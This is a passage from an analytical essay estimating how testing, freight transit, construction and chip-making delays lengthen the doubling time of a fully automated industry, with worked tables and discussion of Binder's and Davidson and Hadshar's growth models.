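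*Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation* (Severson, Attia and colleagues, 2019) showed that data from a cell's early cycles can predict how long it will last. Severson and colleagues cycled 124 cells of one commercial model under 72 fast-charging conditions, and the cells lasted from 150 to 2,300 cycles. Capacity was a poor early guide, since 81% of the cells could hold slightly more charge at cycle 100 than at the start, but the voltage during discharge had already changed. Severson and colleagues compared the discharge curves of cycles 10 and 100 and measured how unevenly the difference was spread over the voltage range. Cells with a more uneven difference failed sooner, probably because they were losing material from the negative electrode, which shifts the voltage well before it reduces capacity.

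The best model predicted cycle life with an average error of 9.1%, compared with at least 30% for always guessing the average life. Because all the cells had the same design, the experiment could not show whether the method works for a new one.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, tested this more directly. They trained their system only on public data from small cylindrical cells and used it to predict the cycle lives of 123 large flat cells from the battery company Farasis. The large cells had eight combinations of materials and design, and most aged differently from the small ones, losing capacity faster towards the end. The system uses a physical model to estimate properties such as how fast lithium moves through the electrodes, and predicts cycle life from these. It needed data from the first 50 cycles of about half the cells.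 The average error in cycle life was 7.2% for 37 groups of similar cells.

The headline saving of 98% in testing time assumes that the company can test only eight cells at once, so that testing all 123 to the end takes 1,333 days. With enough equipment to test them all together, full testing takes 83 days and 50 cycles take 4.2, a saving of 95%. The company also has to make the prototypes. If that takes 30 days, a design generation shortens from 113 days to 34, so designers can fit in about three times as many generations, even though testing is about twenty times faster. According to University of Michigan Engineering's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days’ data* (2026), Farasis funded the study as well as supplying the cells.

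Other recent models do less well on unfamiliar designs. *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025) uses data from 977 batteries aged under 532 sets of conditions. The general model had an average error of 15% on the kinds of lithium-ion cells it was trained on, or 14% after adaptation to each dataset. Without adaptation, it had high errors on large industrial cells and on sodium and zinc batteries. Data from a few such batteries cycled to the end of their lives largely corrected this, but a company with a new design would have to wait for those data.

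*A Hybrid State Space-Attention Architecture for Forecasting the Trajectories of Battery Degradation* (Patel, Rao and Ayhan, 2026) reports capacity errors of only 1% to 7% for ageing conditions absent from training. These errors are measured along the whole ageing curve and are naturally smaller than errors in cycle life, because capacity changes little for much of a battery's life. The model had its smallest capacity error, 0.95%, on sodium batteries, but it predicted the order in which they would wear out less accurately than it did for lithium or zinc batteries.

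The most worrying errors concern cells that fail unusually early. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026), which uses the 2019 data, describes a test cell that lost a tenth of its capacity in 100 cycles, while the fastest-ageing cell in the training set took 214 cycles to lose that much. Every method the study tried did worse on this cell. This is only one cell, but a cell with a new flaw would probably also age faster than any in the training set, and finding such flaws is one of the main reasons to test.

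Prediction also doesn't cover everything that ages a battery. A thousand cycles in 83 days charge a battery as many times as nearly three years of daily use, but the chemicals in the cell have had only 83 days to react. Slow reactions that continue while a battery sits idle need a separate test.

### How far a flaw spreads before it shows

A hidden flaw in every new machine spreads through the stock just as a new process does. If no machines retire, the flaw shows after a years and the stock doubles every d years, the share of machines that have it by then is

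1 − 2^(−a/d)

The steam leaks suggest realistic values for a, since 33,000 hours is 3.8 years and 65,000 hours is 7.4.

| Flaw shows after | Growth of 3% a year | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3% | 29% | 50% | 75% |
| 3.8 years | 11% | 73% | 93% | 99.5% |
| 7.4 years | 20% | 92% | 99.4% | Over 99.99% |

At today's growth rates, most pipes would still be free of the flaw when the first ones leaked, but nearly all would have it if the industry doubled every year.

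The harm from such a flaw depends on whether the machines fail one by one or all have to stop together. If each machine wears out at age a, the owners have to replace only as many as the industry built a years earlier. If production doubles every year and the flaw shows after 7.4 years, replacements take up 0.6% of current production. That share rises to 7% if the flaw shows after 3.8 years, and to half if it destroys machines after one year.

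But if the flaw is so dangerous that owners have to shut down every affected machine at once, the industry shrinks to the size it was when the flawed design was introduced. In the case of the Grade 91 leaks, that would undo 7.4 years of yearly doubling. Repairs could recover much of this if workers can replace the flawed part quickly.

### Old designs, short-lived machines and tests in service

A fast-growing industry can avoid most of these risks by copying old designs. It gives up improvements, but the loss may be acceptable for parts that already work well and make up little of the cost. As with the nickel plants, copying is safest when the copies do the same job under the same conditions as the originals.

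It could also accept more failures. If 5% of machines were useless from the start, k would fall by 5%, and a doubling time of 253 days would rise to 266. A design that raised productivity by 10% would more than make up for that. But a machine with many essential parts can fail often even if each part rarely does. If a machine has 100 such parts and each has a 1% chance of failing, only 37% of the machines will work.

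Short-lived equipment can be a good choice in a fast-growing industry, because early output can help build more machines and is therefore worth more than late output. If the industry doubles every *d* years, a machine that lasts *a* years is worth 1 − 2^(−*a*/*d*) as much as one that lasts forever. With yearly doubling, a three-year machine is worth seven eighths as much as a permanent one, so it is the better choice if it costs at least an eighth less. A five-year machine is worth 97% as much. At growth of 3% a year, a three-year machine would be worth only 9% as much as a permanent one.

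Machines with short lives are also easier to test. With an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a chip that has to last three years at 55 °C needs two weeks of testing at 125 °C instead of six. While growth continued, solar modules would not have to last 25 years or steam pipes 100,000 hours, so many of the hardest extrapolations would be unnecessary. When growth slowed, however, the industry's short-lived machines would be very young, half of them built within the last doubling time, and they would soon wear out together. The industry would need to switch to durable designs some years before that.

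Testing in service lets an industry use a new design before the long-term results arrive. Owners could limit the design to a tenth of new machines, run the earliest ones day and night, and inspect them often. If they then had to withdraw the design, they would lose at most a tenth of the stock, which would take about 55 days to replace if the stock doubles every year. Until the long-term results arrived, the industry would gain only a tenth of the improvement, because most new machines would still use the older design.

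## Freight transit

Machines, parts and raw materials often cross an ocean before anyone can use them. More than 80% of traded goods travel by sea, according to Global Issues' *Maritime trade stagnates amid geopolitical uncertainty* (2026). A container takes five to nine weeks to travel from a Chinese factory through a port in the US or northern Europe, and it spends about half of that time waiting.

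### Sailing and waiting

The freight company Flexport (2026) tracks the median time from the day goods are ready at the factory to the day their container leaves the destination port. The table compares Flexport's August figures with its February figures and with the sailing time at 16 knots (30 km/h), a typical speed for container ships.

| From China to | February 2026 | August 2026 | Sailing at 16 knots | Everything else in August |
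|---|---|---|---|---|
| US West Coast | 34 days | 38 days | 15 days | 23 days |
| Northern Europe, round Africa | 58 days | 58 days | 36 days | 22 days |
| US East Coast, through Panama | 54 days | 66 days | 28 days | 38 days |

Ships themselves usually spend little time in port. The median for container ships in 2024 was 0.8 days, according to *Review of maritime transport 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade agency. The average wait for a berth that December was six hours in developed countries and eleven in developing ones. Stays are longer at busy ports. Container ships averaged 3.8 days at Los Angeles in December 2025, according to Shanghai Shipping Exchange's *Average berthing time of ocean-going international container ships in major global ports*.

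Containers wait much longer than ships. They must reach port before the ship does, and after unloading they need customs clearance and a truck or train. The World Bank's *Why smarter logistics are essential for trade growth and jobs* reports that containers leave the most efficient ports within three days of unloading but can spend more than three weeks in the least efficient, partly because of slow customs procedures. Nearly half of container shipments change ships, which adds about 18 days each time, according to UzDaily's *World Bank Introduces New Logistics Index LPI 2.0*.

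A freight train from China to western Europe usually takes two to three weeks between terminals. It averages only 20 to 35 km/h because containers must change trains where the track gauge changes and wait at borders. A cargo plane crosses the Pacific in about 12 hours, but collection, handling and customs usually bring the door-to-door time to three to seven days.

War disrupted several sea routes in 2026. Traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, fell from about 129 ships a day in February to fewer than ten in early March, according to Schuler's *Hormuz Shockwaves* (2026). Diverted ships then crowded other ports. By May, some were waiting up to seven days for a berth at Singapore, according to Flexport's *CIT Rejects Government's Stay Request* (2026). gCaptain's *Container Contagion* describes a World Bank study in which ships that arrive in clusters overwhelm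 even well-equipped ports. Kingman's formula, which applies to ports as well as chip fabs, includes this effect of irregular arrivals. The Panama Canal also tightened its limits on how deep ships may sit in the water, which may explain part of the 12-day increase in transit time to the US East Coast.

The time to Europe hardly changed because most container ships had been avoiding the Red Sea since the end of 2023. Going round Africa makes the voyage about 30% longer (Schuler, 2026, *UNCTAD Forecasts Zero Growth in Global Maritime Trade in 2026*). By mid-October, container lines had moved 63% of their Far East-Europe capacity back to the Suez Canal (Ship & Bunker, *Container Lines Shift 63% of Far East-Europe Capacity Back to Suez Canal*). The shift should save about eight days of sailing. The logistics company DHL expects schedules to take another six to twelve months to settle, and estimates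 that congestion is holding up more than 10% of the world's container fleet (Schuler, 2026, *Suez Canal Return Won't Resolve Global Shipping Congestion, DHL Warns*).

A voyage delays the cargo and also occupies the ship, so a longer route needs more ships to keep the same schedule. If each ship spends 20 days of every round trip in port, a weekly service between China and northern Europe needs 11 ships via Suez and 13 around Africa.

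### Why ships are slow

Water resists a hull with a force that rises roughly with the square of its speed. Power is force multiplied by speed, so

power ∝ v³

A ship's propulsion power rises with v³ and its voyage time falls as 1/v, so the fuel for a given voyage rises with v². Halving the voyage time therefore takes eight times the power and four times the fuel. Sailing 20% slower cuts fuel use by 36%.

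A ship that carries 10,000 standard containers and needs 20 megawatts at 16 knots burns about 1,200 tonnes of fuel from Shanghai to Los Angeles. At 32 knots it would arrive 7.4 days sooner and burn 4,800 tonnes. At $1,000 a tonne, the extra fuel would cost about $360 per container.

For a container holding $50,000 of goods, arriving 7.4 days sooner saves about $50 in interest at 5% a year, which wouldn't justify buying the extra fuel. In an industry that doubled every year, the time saved would be worth about $710. But the ship would need 160 megawatts, about twice the output of the largest marine diesel engines, and a fast hull loses more energy to waves than the cube rule accounts for. Those costs could easily cancel the gain, though a smaller increase in speed might be worthwhile.

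Shortening the waits would save more time than speeding up the ships, and it would need no extra fuel. On the route to the US West Coast, doubling the ship's speed saves about a week, while the steps other than sailing take more than three weeks.

### What a day is worth to traders

*Time as a Trade Barrier* (Hummels and Schaur, 2013) estimates what traders pay to save a day in transit. It models how exporters choose between air and sea, using US import data in which the extra cost of air freight and the length of the sea voyage both vary widely. In the model, a longer voyage shifts trade towards air, and a higher air freight cost shifts it back towards sea. If one more day at sea shifts as much trade to air as a cut in the air freight cost equal to 1% of the goods' value, a day is worth 1% of that value.

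One study found that each day in transit is equivalent to a tariff of 0.6% to 2.1%. *Revisiting Time as a Trade Barrier* (2019) used a different method and found that a day of border procedures is equivalent to a tariff of 0.82 percentage points, mainly because of the time spent preparing documents.

These values are far above the cost of the capital tied up, which is about 0.014% a day at 5% interest. Even in an industry that doubled every year, that cost would be only 0.19% a day. It would reach 0.6% if the industry doubled in just under four months, and 2.1% if it doubled in about one month. Traders must therefore be paying mostly to avoid other problems, such as having to guess demand weeks ahead or stopping an assembly line for a missing part. Hummels and Schaur found that trade in parts and components was the most sensitive to time.

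The estimate probably doesn't apply to all freight. Suppose flying goods across the Pacific costs $5 a kilogram more than shipping them and saves 33 days. If each day saved were worth 0.6% of the goods' value, it would pay to fly anything worth more than about $25 a kilogram, but a lot of machinery above that value still goes by sea.

### Transit as a charge on growth

Transit raises the effective cost of a good in the same way as any other delay, by a factor of 2^(t/d) for t days in transit and a doubling time of d days. Thirty days afloat add 6% if the industry doubles every year and 100% if it doubles every month. For the journeys above, the charge is:

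| Journey | Growth of 3% a year | Doubling every year | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air, 5 days | 0.04% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Train to Europe, 18 days | 0.1% | 3% | 7% | 52% |
| Ship to US West Coast, 38 days | 0.3% | 7% | 16% | 141% |
| Ship to US East Coast, 66 days | 0.5% | 13% | 28% | 359% |

Freight transit lengthens the doubling time more when more of the industry's capital has to travel. With k = 1, a 38-day journey adds about three days to a doubling time of 253 days if a tenth of all capital travels, and 25 days if all of it does. With k = 12, the same journey raises the doubling time from 21 days to 25 if a tenth travels, and to 40 if all of it does.

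### A battery cell that makes four voyages

Many products cross the sea more than once before they are finished. A lithium-ion cell might start as ore in Western Australia. A refinery in China turns the ore into lithium hydroxide, a plant in South Korea makes that into electrode material, a factory in Poland builds the cell, and a customer in the eastern US installs it. The times below are estimates that use Flexport's figure for the leg to Europe and include 22 days of waiting in the Atlantic leg.

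| Leg | Sailing | Total | Share of the cell's cost already spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia to China, ore | 12 days | 18 days | 5% |
| China to South Korea, lithium hydroxide | 1 day | 7 days | 15% |
| South Korea to Poland, electrode material | 36 days | 58 days | 30% |
| Poland to US East Coast, finished cell | 11 days | 33 days | 100% |
| All four | 60 days | 116 days | |

In an industry that doubled every year, 116 days of transit would add about 11% to the cell's cost, based on the invented cost shares in the table. The increase would be 25% if all the money were spent before the first leg, but little has been spent by the early legs. More than half of the 11% comes from shipping the finished cell across the Atlantic. If the industry doubled every month, transit would make the cell more than four times as expensive.

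If all three plants were next to the customer in the US, only the ore would have to cross an ocean. At yearly doubling, even 45 days at sea would then add less than half a per cent to the cell's cost. Moving the plants together therefore removes nearly all of the charge, even though the ore travels further.

### Flying parts and keeping stocks

Whether flying pays depends on the value of the goods per kilogram. With the same assumptions as before, an extra $5 a kilogram to save 33 days, the capital saved justifies flying goods worth more than these amounts:

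| Growth of the industry | Worth flying above |
|---|---|
| Interest at 5% a year | $1,100 per kg |
| Doubling every year | $77 per kg |
| Doubling every 6 months | $37 per kg |
| Doubling every month | $4.40 per kg |

Racks of AI processors cost about $2,000 a kilogram, so they are worth flying even now. If industry doubled every year, the benefit of flying industrial robots, which cost very roughly $50 to $100 a kilogram, would be close to the added expense. Steel, at under a dollar a kilogram, would still go by sea even if industry doubled every month. Air freight also needs about a tonne of fuel to carry a tonne of cargo across the Pacific, compared with 12 kg for the ship in the earlier example, so an industry that flew most of its machines would need many more aircraft and much more fuel. Safety rules also ban lithium-ion batteries shipped on their own from passenger planes and limit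 how much charge they may hold on cargo planes.

Keeping a month's stock near the user doesn't shorten transit and, by Little's law, adds another month between making a part and using it. Stocks are useful because ships are often late. In February 2026 the best of the big shipping alliances ran on time 60% of the time, with an average delay of 1.5 days, and the worst 9%, with an average delay of 6.6 days, according to Xeneta's *Schedule Reliability Scorecard* (2026).

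A small stock of parts can prevent a much larger loss. If industry doubles every year, holding up a machine for a week loses 1.3% of the machine's value. When a late part worth 1% of the machine causes the delay, the loss is more than the part is worth. Keeping that part in stock for a week loses about a hundredth as much.

### Building plants beside each other

Placing plants together removes the waits as well as the sailing, but it may mean replacing one large plant that served the world with several small ones. Engineers often assume that the cost of a process plant rises with its capacity to the power 0.6, so four quarter-size plants cost 4 × 0.25^0.6 ≈ 1.74 times as much as one full-size plant. If the plant accounts for a fifth of the product's cost, splitting it into four makes the product 15% more expensive. Avoiding a 38-day voyage is worth only 7% if industry doubles every year,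 which wouldn't justify the split, but if it doubles every six months, the benefit is about equal to the added cost.

Growth soon reduces this loss. After two doublings, the industry needs four full-size plants anyway, and can put one in each region at no extra cost per unit of output. The problem lasts longer for suppliers whose skills are hard to copy. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines, and it depends on other specialists for parts such as the mirrors. A second ASML on another continent would need its own trained staff and suppliers, and would have to relearn much of what the first learned. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes and costs around $200 million, or $1,100 a kilogram, so flying it in pieces is much easier than duplicating the company that makes it.

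### Ore, fuel and large transformers

Ore is far too cheap to fly. Iron ore costs roughly $100 a tonne, and air freight would add $5 a kilogram, 50 times the price of the ore. A slow voyage matters little, since even if industry doubles every year, the delay from 30 days at sea adds only about $6 a tonne. Processing ore near the mine mainly reduces the number of ships needed. Copper concentrate, for example, is only about a quarter to a third copper, so smelting it before shipping removes most of the weight.

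Fuel is also cheap for its weight, but users need a continuous supply, so a blocked route can stop production within weeks. Schuler reports that about a quarter of seaborne oil normally passes through Hormuz, and tankers inside the Gulf have no other way out. Solar-powered industry would be less exposed, because a panel is shipped once and then produces electricity for decades.

The largest power transformers weigh 200 to 400 tonnes without their oil. The biggest cargo planes in regular service lift up to about 150 tonnes, so these transformers have to go by ship, then by barge, special rail wagon or slow road trailer. The haulier may have to check or strengthen bridges along the route. Buying three single-phase units instead of one large three-phase unit makes each load lighter but usually costs more in total. Making a large transformer takes about three months, so five weeks of transport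 would add more than a third to the time before the transformer could be used. A factory on the same continent would avoid most of that delay.

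## Adding the delays up over one replication cycle

Suppose an industry run by machines builds one more plant like those it already owns. This requires two chains of production that meet at the site. One turns ore into steel, steel into machines, and machines and concrete into a plant. The other turns quartz into chips, and chips into the controllers that run the machines. The estimates below assume that the mines, steelworks and fabs supplying the plant already exist.

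### From ore to a running plant

| Step (days) | Present practice | Best demonstrated | Process time alone | During construction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ore to the steelworks | 18 | 2 | 0 | No |
| Ore to finished steel | 6 | 3 | 1 | No |
| Steel to finished machines | 63 | 21 | 3 | Yes |
| Machines to the site | 38 | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Constructing the plant | 548 | 168 | 3 | – |
| Installation and start-up | 213 | 112 | 3 | No |
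| Sum of all steps | 886 | 311 | 10 | |
| Time from first ore to first output | 785 | 285 | 7 | |

The present-practice case assumes that a factory takes 18 months to build and then seven months to start up, the average in the RAND study. The best demonstrated case uses the times for Tesla's Shanghai factory, which took 168 days to build and about 112 more to reach trial production. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts most manufacturing cycles at one to three weeks, and the table includes three such cycles to make parts, assemblies and finished machines.

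The process-time column assumes that all the plants stand side by side and that work never stops, so it consists almost entirely of smelting, heat treatment, three one-day concrete pours and the first heating of a furnace lining. The three days for machines is a guess for ordinary machines. A large turbine rotor needs more than two weeks in furnaces.

Machines currently take 125 days to make and deliver, starting from ore, so they are ready long before the building. Making them faster would tie up less capital, but the plant would not start producing any sooner.

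### From quartz to a controller

| Step (days) | Present practice | Best demonstrated | Process time alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quartz to crystal | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Processing a wafer with 80 layers | 120 | 44 | 26 |
| Packaging and testing | 42 | 21 | 7 |
| Assembling and delivering controllers | 26 | 12 | 1 |
| Total | 199 | 87 | 43 |

The 44-day and 26-day figures are the chip industry's old targets for hot and super-hot lots, which fabs meet for only a few wafers at a time. The last two figures in the process-time column are guesses.

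The plant needs its controllers when start-up begins. In both present and best practice, the chips can be made from start to finish while the plant is being built. But if only process times counted, the rest of the plant would be ready before the chips. The controllers would take 43 days and start-up another three, for a cycle of 46 days, although everything else could be done in seven.

### From cycle times to doubling times

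How much these cycles slow growth depends on when the industry spends the money. The lower figures in the next table are for spending evenly over the cycle, and the higher figures are for spending everything on the first day.

| | Cycle | Doubling time, k = 1 | Doubling time, k = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0 days | 253 days | 21 days |
| Process time alone | 46 days | 269–283 days | 35–44 days |
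| Best demonstrated | 285 days | 342–410 days | 84–116 days |
| Present practice | 785 days | 474–614 days | 165–228 days |

At k = 1 with even spending, delays in present practice add 221 days to the doubling time, and process times account for only 16 of them. The rest come from queues, working hours, transport and the order in which people do things. A one-year ramp-up would add another ten weeks in present practice and about twelve weeks in the best demonstrated case.

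The process-time row is probably too pessimistic at k = 12, because it delays all capital until the chips are ready. If chips are 1% of capital and everything else takes seven days, the doubling time is about 26 days.

### Binder's model

Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* does a similar calculation for the whole US economy. Its input-output tables cover 398 industries, and the model includes how much of every capital good each industry needs per dollar of yearly output. If a good takes τ years to enter service, Binder multiplies the amount needed by e^(rτ), the same factor as in the delay equation. Since the growth rate r is also the unknown, he guesses a value, inflates the requirements, calculates the resulting growth rate, and repeats until the two rates agree.

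The model has one delay for structures, which make up about 49% of capital by value, and another for everything else. Builders spend money gradually during construction, so the effective delay for structures is about half the construction time. A six-month delay in the table below therefore represents about a year of building.

The table gives annual growth rates, with doubling times in brackets, for an economy that runs its plants around the clock and reinvests everything.

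| Equipment delay | Structures: none | Structures: 6 months | Structures: 1 year | Structures: 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 (10.5 months) | 0.68 (12.2) | 0.60 (13.9) | 0.49 (17.0) |
| 5 weeks | 0.75 (11.1) | 0.66 (12.6) | 0.59 (14.1) | 0.48 (17.3) |
| 6 months | 0.64 (13.0) | 0.58 (14.3) | 0.54 (15.4) | 0.46 (18.1) |

With k = 0.79 and capital split between structures (delayed one year) and equipment (delayed six months), the simple equation for a slow component gives 0.53. The full model gives 0.54, so the industrial detail matters for estimating k but hardly at all for estimating the effect of these delays.

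Binder's combined case also includes more expensive mining and energy, which lower growth from 0.79 to 0.70. Delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment then lower it to 0.59, a doubling time of 14 months. Consumption has a larger effect than either the higher costs or the delays. When Binder adds a standard economic model of how much people choose to save, growth falls to 0.32, a doubling time of 2.2 years.

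All these rates are for an economy that already makes the right mixture of goods. Binder also models the transition from today's economy, which makes too few machines and metals to grow this fast. In that model, average delays of only 0.3 to 0.5 years lengthen the first doubling of electricity output from 2.4 years to about four, and a uniform one-year delay would lengthen it to 5.6. Delays therefore matter more in the first decade after full automation than the steady growth rates suggest.

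### Where the model is weakest

With k = 0.79 and even spending, the worked cycle gives a doubling time of 13.5 months at the best demonstrated speeds and 18 months in present practice. Binder's table gives 12.6 months for two delays, one of six months and one of five weeks. His doubling time is slightly shorter than the best demonstrated case mainly because his delays allow so little time for start-up. Only half the construction time counts as delay because spending is spread across it, but start-up counts in full because the whole plant is already paid for and idle. Adding a three-month start-up to both of Binder's delays would lengthen the doubling time by about seven weeks.

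Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives each industry's goods their own delay and adds a commissioning delay for 19 industries, including mining, metals and chip fabs. Growth comes out at 0.68, compared with 0.63 for the two-group version, though Part 1's table has 0.66 for the same delays. Binder concludes that the finer detail changes little. That seems right at this growth rate, but the comparison is a weak test. The 0.68 appears to come from the scenario in which AI has already cut delays to the fastest demonstrated times, so it reflects shorter delays as well as more detail.

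Averages can also hide a small but very slow input. Suppose mines are 3% of capital and take three years to build. At Binder's combined growth rate of 0.59, counting their delay separately instead of averaging it in adds only about two weeks to the doubling time. But at 1.84, the highest rate in Part 3, mines would require 45 times as much capital as they would without delay. That is more than the whole economy would need if nothing had to wait, so growth could not be that fast unless mines opened sooner.

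Sceptics most often raise the example of chip-making equipment. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* argues that even with human-level AI and humanoid robots, growth in chip manufacturing might rise by only 20% to 30% in the next two to three years. It cites lead times of 12 to 18 months for lithography machines and the need to improve yields by trial and error. This is plausible as a short-run forecast, because makers can't deliver machines they haven't started. It is less informative about steady growth. If the equipment is 1% of capital (an invented share) and takes 18 months, it adds eight days to the doubling time at k = 1 and raises it from 21 days to 70 at k = 12.

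Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, raise a more general version of this worry. They argue that "weak links" limit the growth explosion that automation might otherwise cause. A slow input with no substitute is a weak link in this sense, and it holds growth back more as everything else gets faster.

Part 1 also assumes that production methods stay as they were in 2017, which makes its growth estimate too low. Part 3 removes buildings and services that exist only for human workers, such as offices, and this raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88. Cheap robot labour also makes some old methods attractive again. A 1947 steel mill used more workers but less machinery per tonne than a modern one, and a self-copying economy is short of machinery. In Binder's model, each comparable good can use the best recipe from any of five years between 1947 and 2017. With the most reliable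 comparisons and no human-only capital, growth reaches 1.12. With every adjustment, it reaches 1.69 to 1.84.

Binder's central range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The upper end depends on rough guesses, including how well a 2017 economy could use goods made by 1947 methods. Still, assuming that methods stay fixed seems to cause a bigger error than the choice of delays. Better methods also make the remaining delays limit growth more, so the growth rate rises by less than the saving in capital would suggest.

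The transition model's planner has perfect foresight, which is harder to correct for. It orders every component at the right time and in the right amount, whereas real companies would order too few of some components and leave finished plants waiting for them. If the average plant waited an extra three months, the doubling time would rise by about six weeks, assuming k = 1 and an existing half-year delay. Mistakes would probably be worst during the first doubling, when nobody has experience with growth this fast.

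### Doubling in weeks or days

*The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* argues for much faster growth, claiming that factories already double capital in a few weeks to a few months and that an economy able to manufacture its workers might double every month or so. To grow that fast with the best demonstrated cycle of 285 days, each unit of capital would have to make about 850 copies of itself a year. If the cycle included only process times, it would have to make about 15. Monthly doubling therefore requires eliminating most of the waiting and making machines far more productive.

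In their note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar argue that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. They point out that small organisms multiply faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface area for their weight and can take in material faster. Bacteria can double in hours but may be too simple to build an industry, so Davidson and Hadshar look at animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

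Animals such as fruit flies can copy themselves quickly despite being complicated, but a fruit fly eats sugars and proteins that other organisms have made, while an industry has to start from rock. A fairer comparison would include the time it takes to grow the fruit the fly eats.

Davidson and Hadshar also describe how industry might reach such speeds. In most industries, production has to double a few times before costs halve, and they expect the number of robots to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. Going from yearly to weekly doubling requires the growth rate to double almost six times, which would take roughly two to ten years if this trend continued. They roughly estimate that doubling times would fall below a day before the Earth ran out of room for robots.

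Cheaper robots raise k, but they don't make concrete harden faster. If the cycle stayed at 285 days, a 52-fold fall in cost would shorten the doubling time from 342 days to 53. For it to fall to a week, the learning curves would have to apply to delays too, but Davidson and Hadshar's evidence is about costs.

The next table shows which delays the industry would have to eliminate. Each figure is the factor by which a delay multiplies an item's cost, assuming the industry pays for the item at the start. The factory is an exception, because the industry spreads that spending evenly over time.

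| Delay | Length | Doubling every month | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fast concrete pours | 3 days | 1.07 | 1.3 |
| Making a chip-grade crystal | 9 days | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Processing a wafer at super-hot speed | 26 days | 1.8 | 13 |
| Shipping from China to the US West Coast | 38 days | 2.4 | 43 |
| Heating a new coke oven | 60 days | 3.9 | 380 |
| Building a factory in 168 days | 168 days | 12 | About 1 million |

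An industry that doubled monthly could tolerate the first three, and sea freight for cheap materials. To double weekly, it would have to give up ocean shipping, coke ovens and anything like a present-day construction project. Chips could make up only a very small part of its capital. It would also have to open new mines in weeks or rely on ore scraped from the surface.

Binder has made a more detailed estimate for solar power, using thin plastic panels that last a year, iron batteries and factories designed for quick construction. Based on energy alone, such a system could double in ten days to a month, even with up to 12 days of transport and waiting at each link in the supply chain. A doubling time of weeks therefore looks physically possible for bulk materials and electricity. Binder acknowledges that this does not settle the question for robots and chips, whose supply chains are longer.

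### Smaller machines, cheaper buildings and stockpiles

In the comments on Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader who had studied self-copying machine shops suggested that most industrial processes run N times faster when everything is N times smaller. The reader chose machines a fifth of normal size and calculated a doubling time of about five weeks. A few of these machines could make full-sized goods while the rest kept multiplying.

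Making machines smaller speeds up processes whose time depends on thickness. A casting or a piece of insulation one fifth as thick heats or dries 25 times as fast. Small machines also need lighter foundations, and they can fly. But shrinking a robot doesn't make cement react faster or reduce the number of layers in the robot's chips. Using simpler chips would help more. At the super-hot pace, a chip with 40 layers takes 13 days instead of 26, which would cut the cost multiplier for weekly doubling from 13 to 3.6.

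Cheap, short-lived buildings would help at much lower growth rates because early output is worth more than late output, which is also why short-lived machines help. Binder estimates in Part 3 that lighter and less durable capital could raise the growth rate from 0.68 to nearly 0.85, shortening the doubling time from about 12 months to 10. Structures account for about half of the gain. Binder also argued for disposable infrastructure in an interview with Forethought.

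These figures are uncertain because the AI model Claude estimated how far engineers could lighten each kind of capital, and Binder says the estimates aren't based on measurements. Some parts can't be lightened much. However soon the owner plans to scrap them, a foundation has to carry its load and a cable has to carry its current.

Light buildings also go up faster, but at these growth rates that is the smaller benefit. Cutting construction from a year to six months raises growth from 0.66 to 0.70 in Binder's table, which shortens each doubling by about three weeks. If industry doubled every month or week, speed would matter far more than cost, and it would make sense to put machines in tents if they could work there, though the machines in a chip fab could not.

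Stockpiles are useful mainly at the start. If an industry doubled every week and controllers took 43 days to make, it could avoid waiting for them during one 43-day cycle by starting with a stock about 70 times as large as the number in service. If controllers made up 1% of the industry's capital, that stock would cost about 70% as much as everything the industry owned. The cycle would use up the stock, and the industry would need one 70 times as large to avoid waiting during the next.

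A reader of the Forethought article proposed going through the slow steps only once. Small biological robots would multiply as fast as fruit flies, then merge into larger ones that could build ordinary mines and factories. If the small robots doubled every week, they would multiply a thousandfold in ten weeks. Building the large plants would take another 285 days at the best demonstrated speed, for a total of just under a year. Ten doublings of ordinary industry at k = 1 would take more than nine years. But nobody knows how to make such robots, and they would have to do the work of a thousand times as many builders at once, with a thousand times as much steel and concrete.
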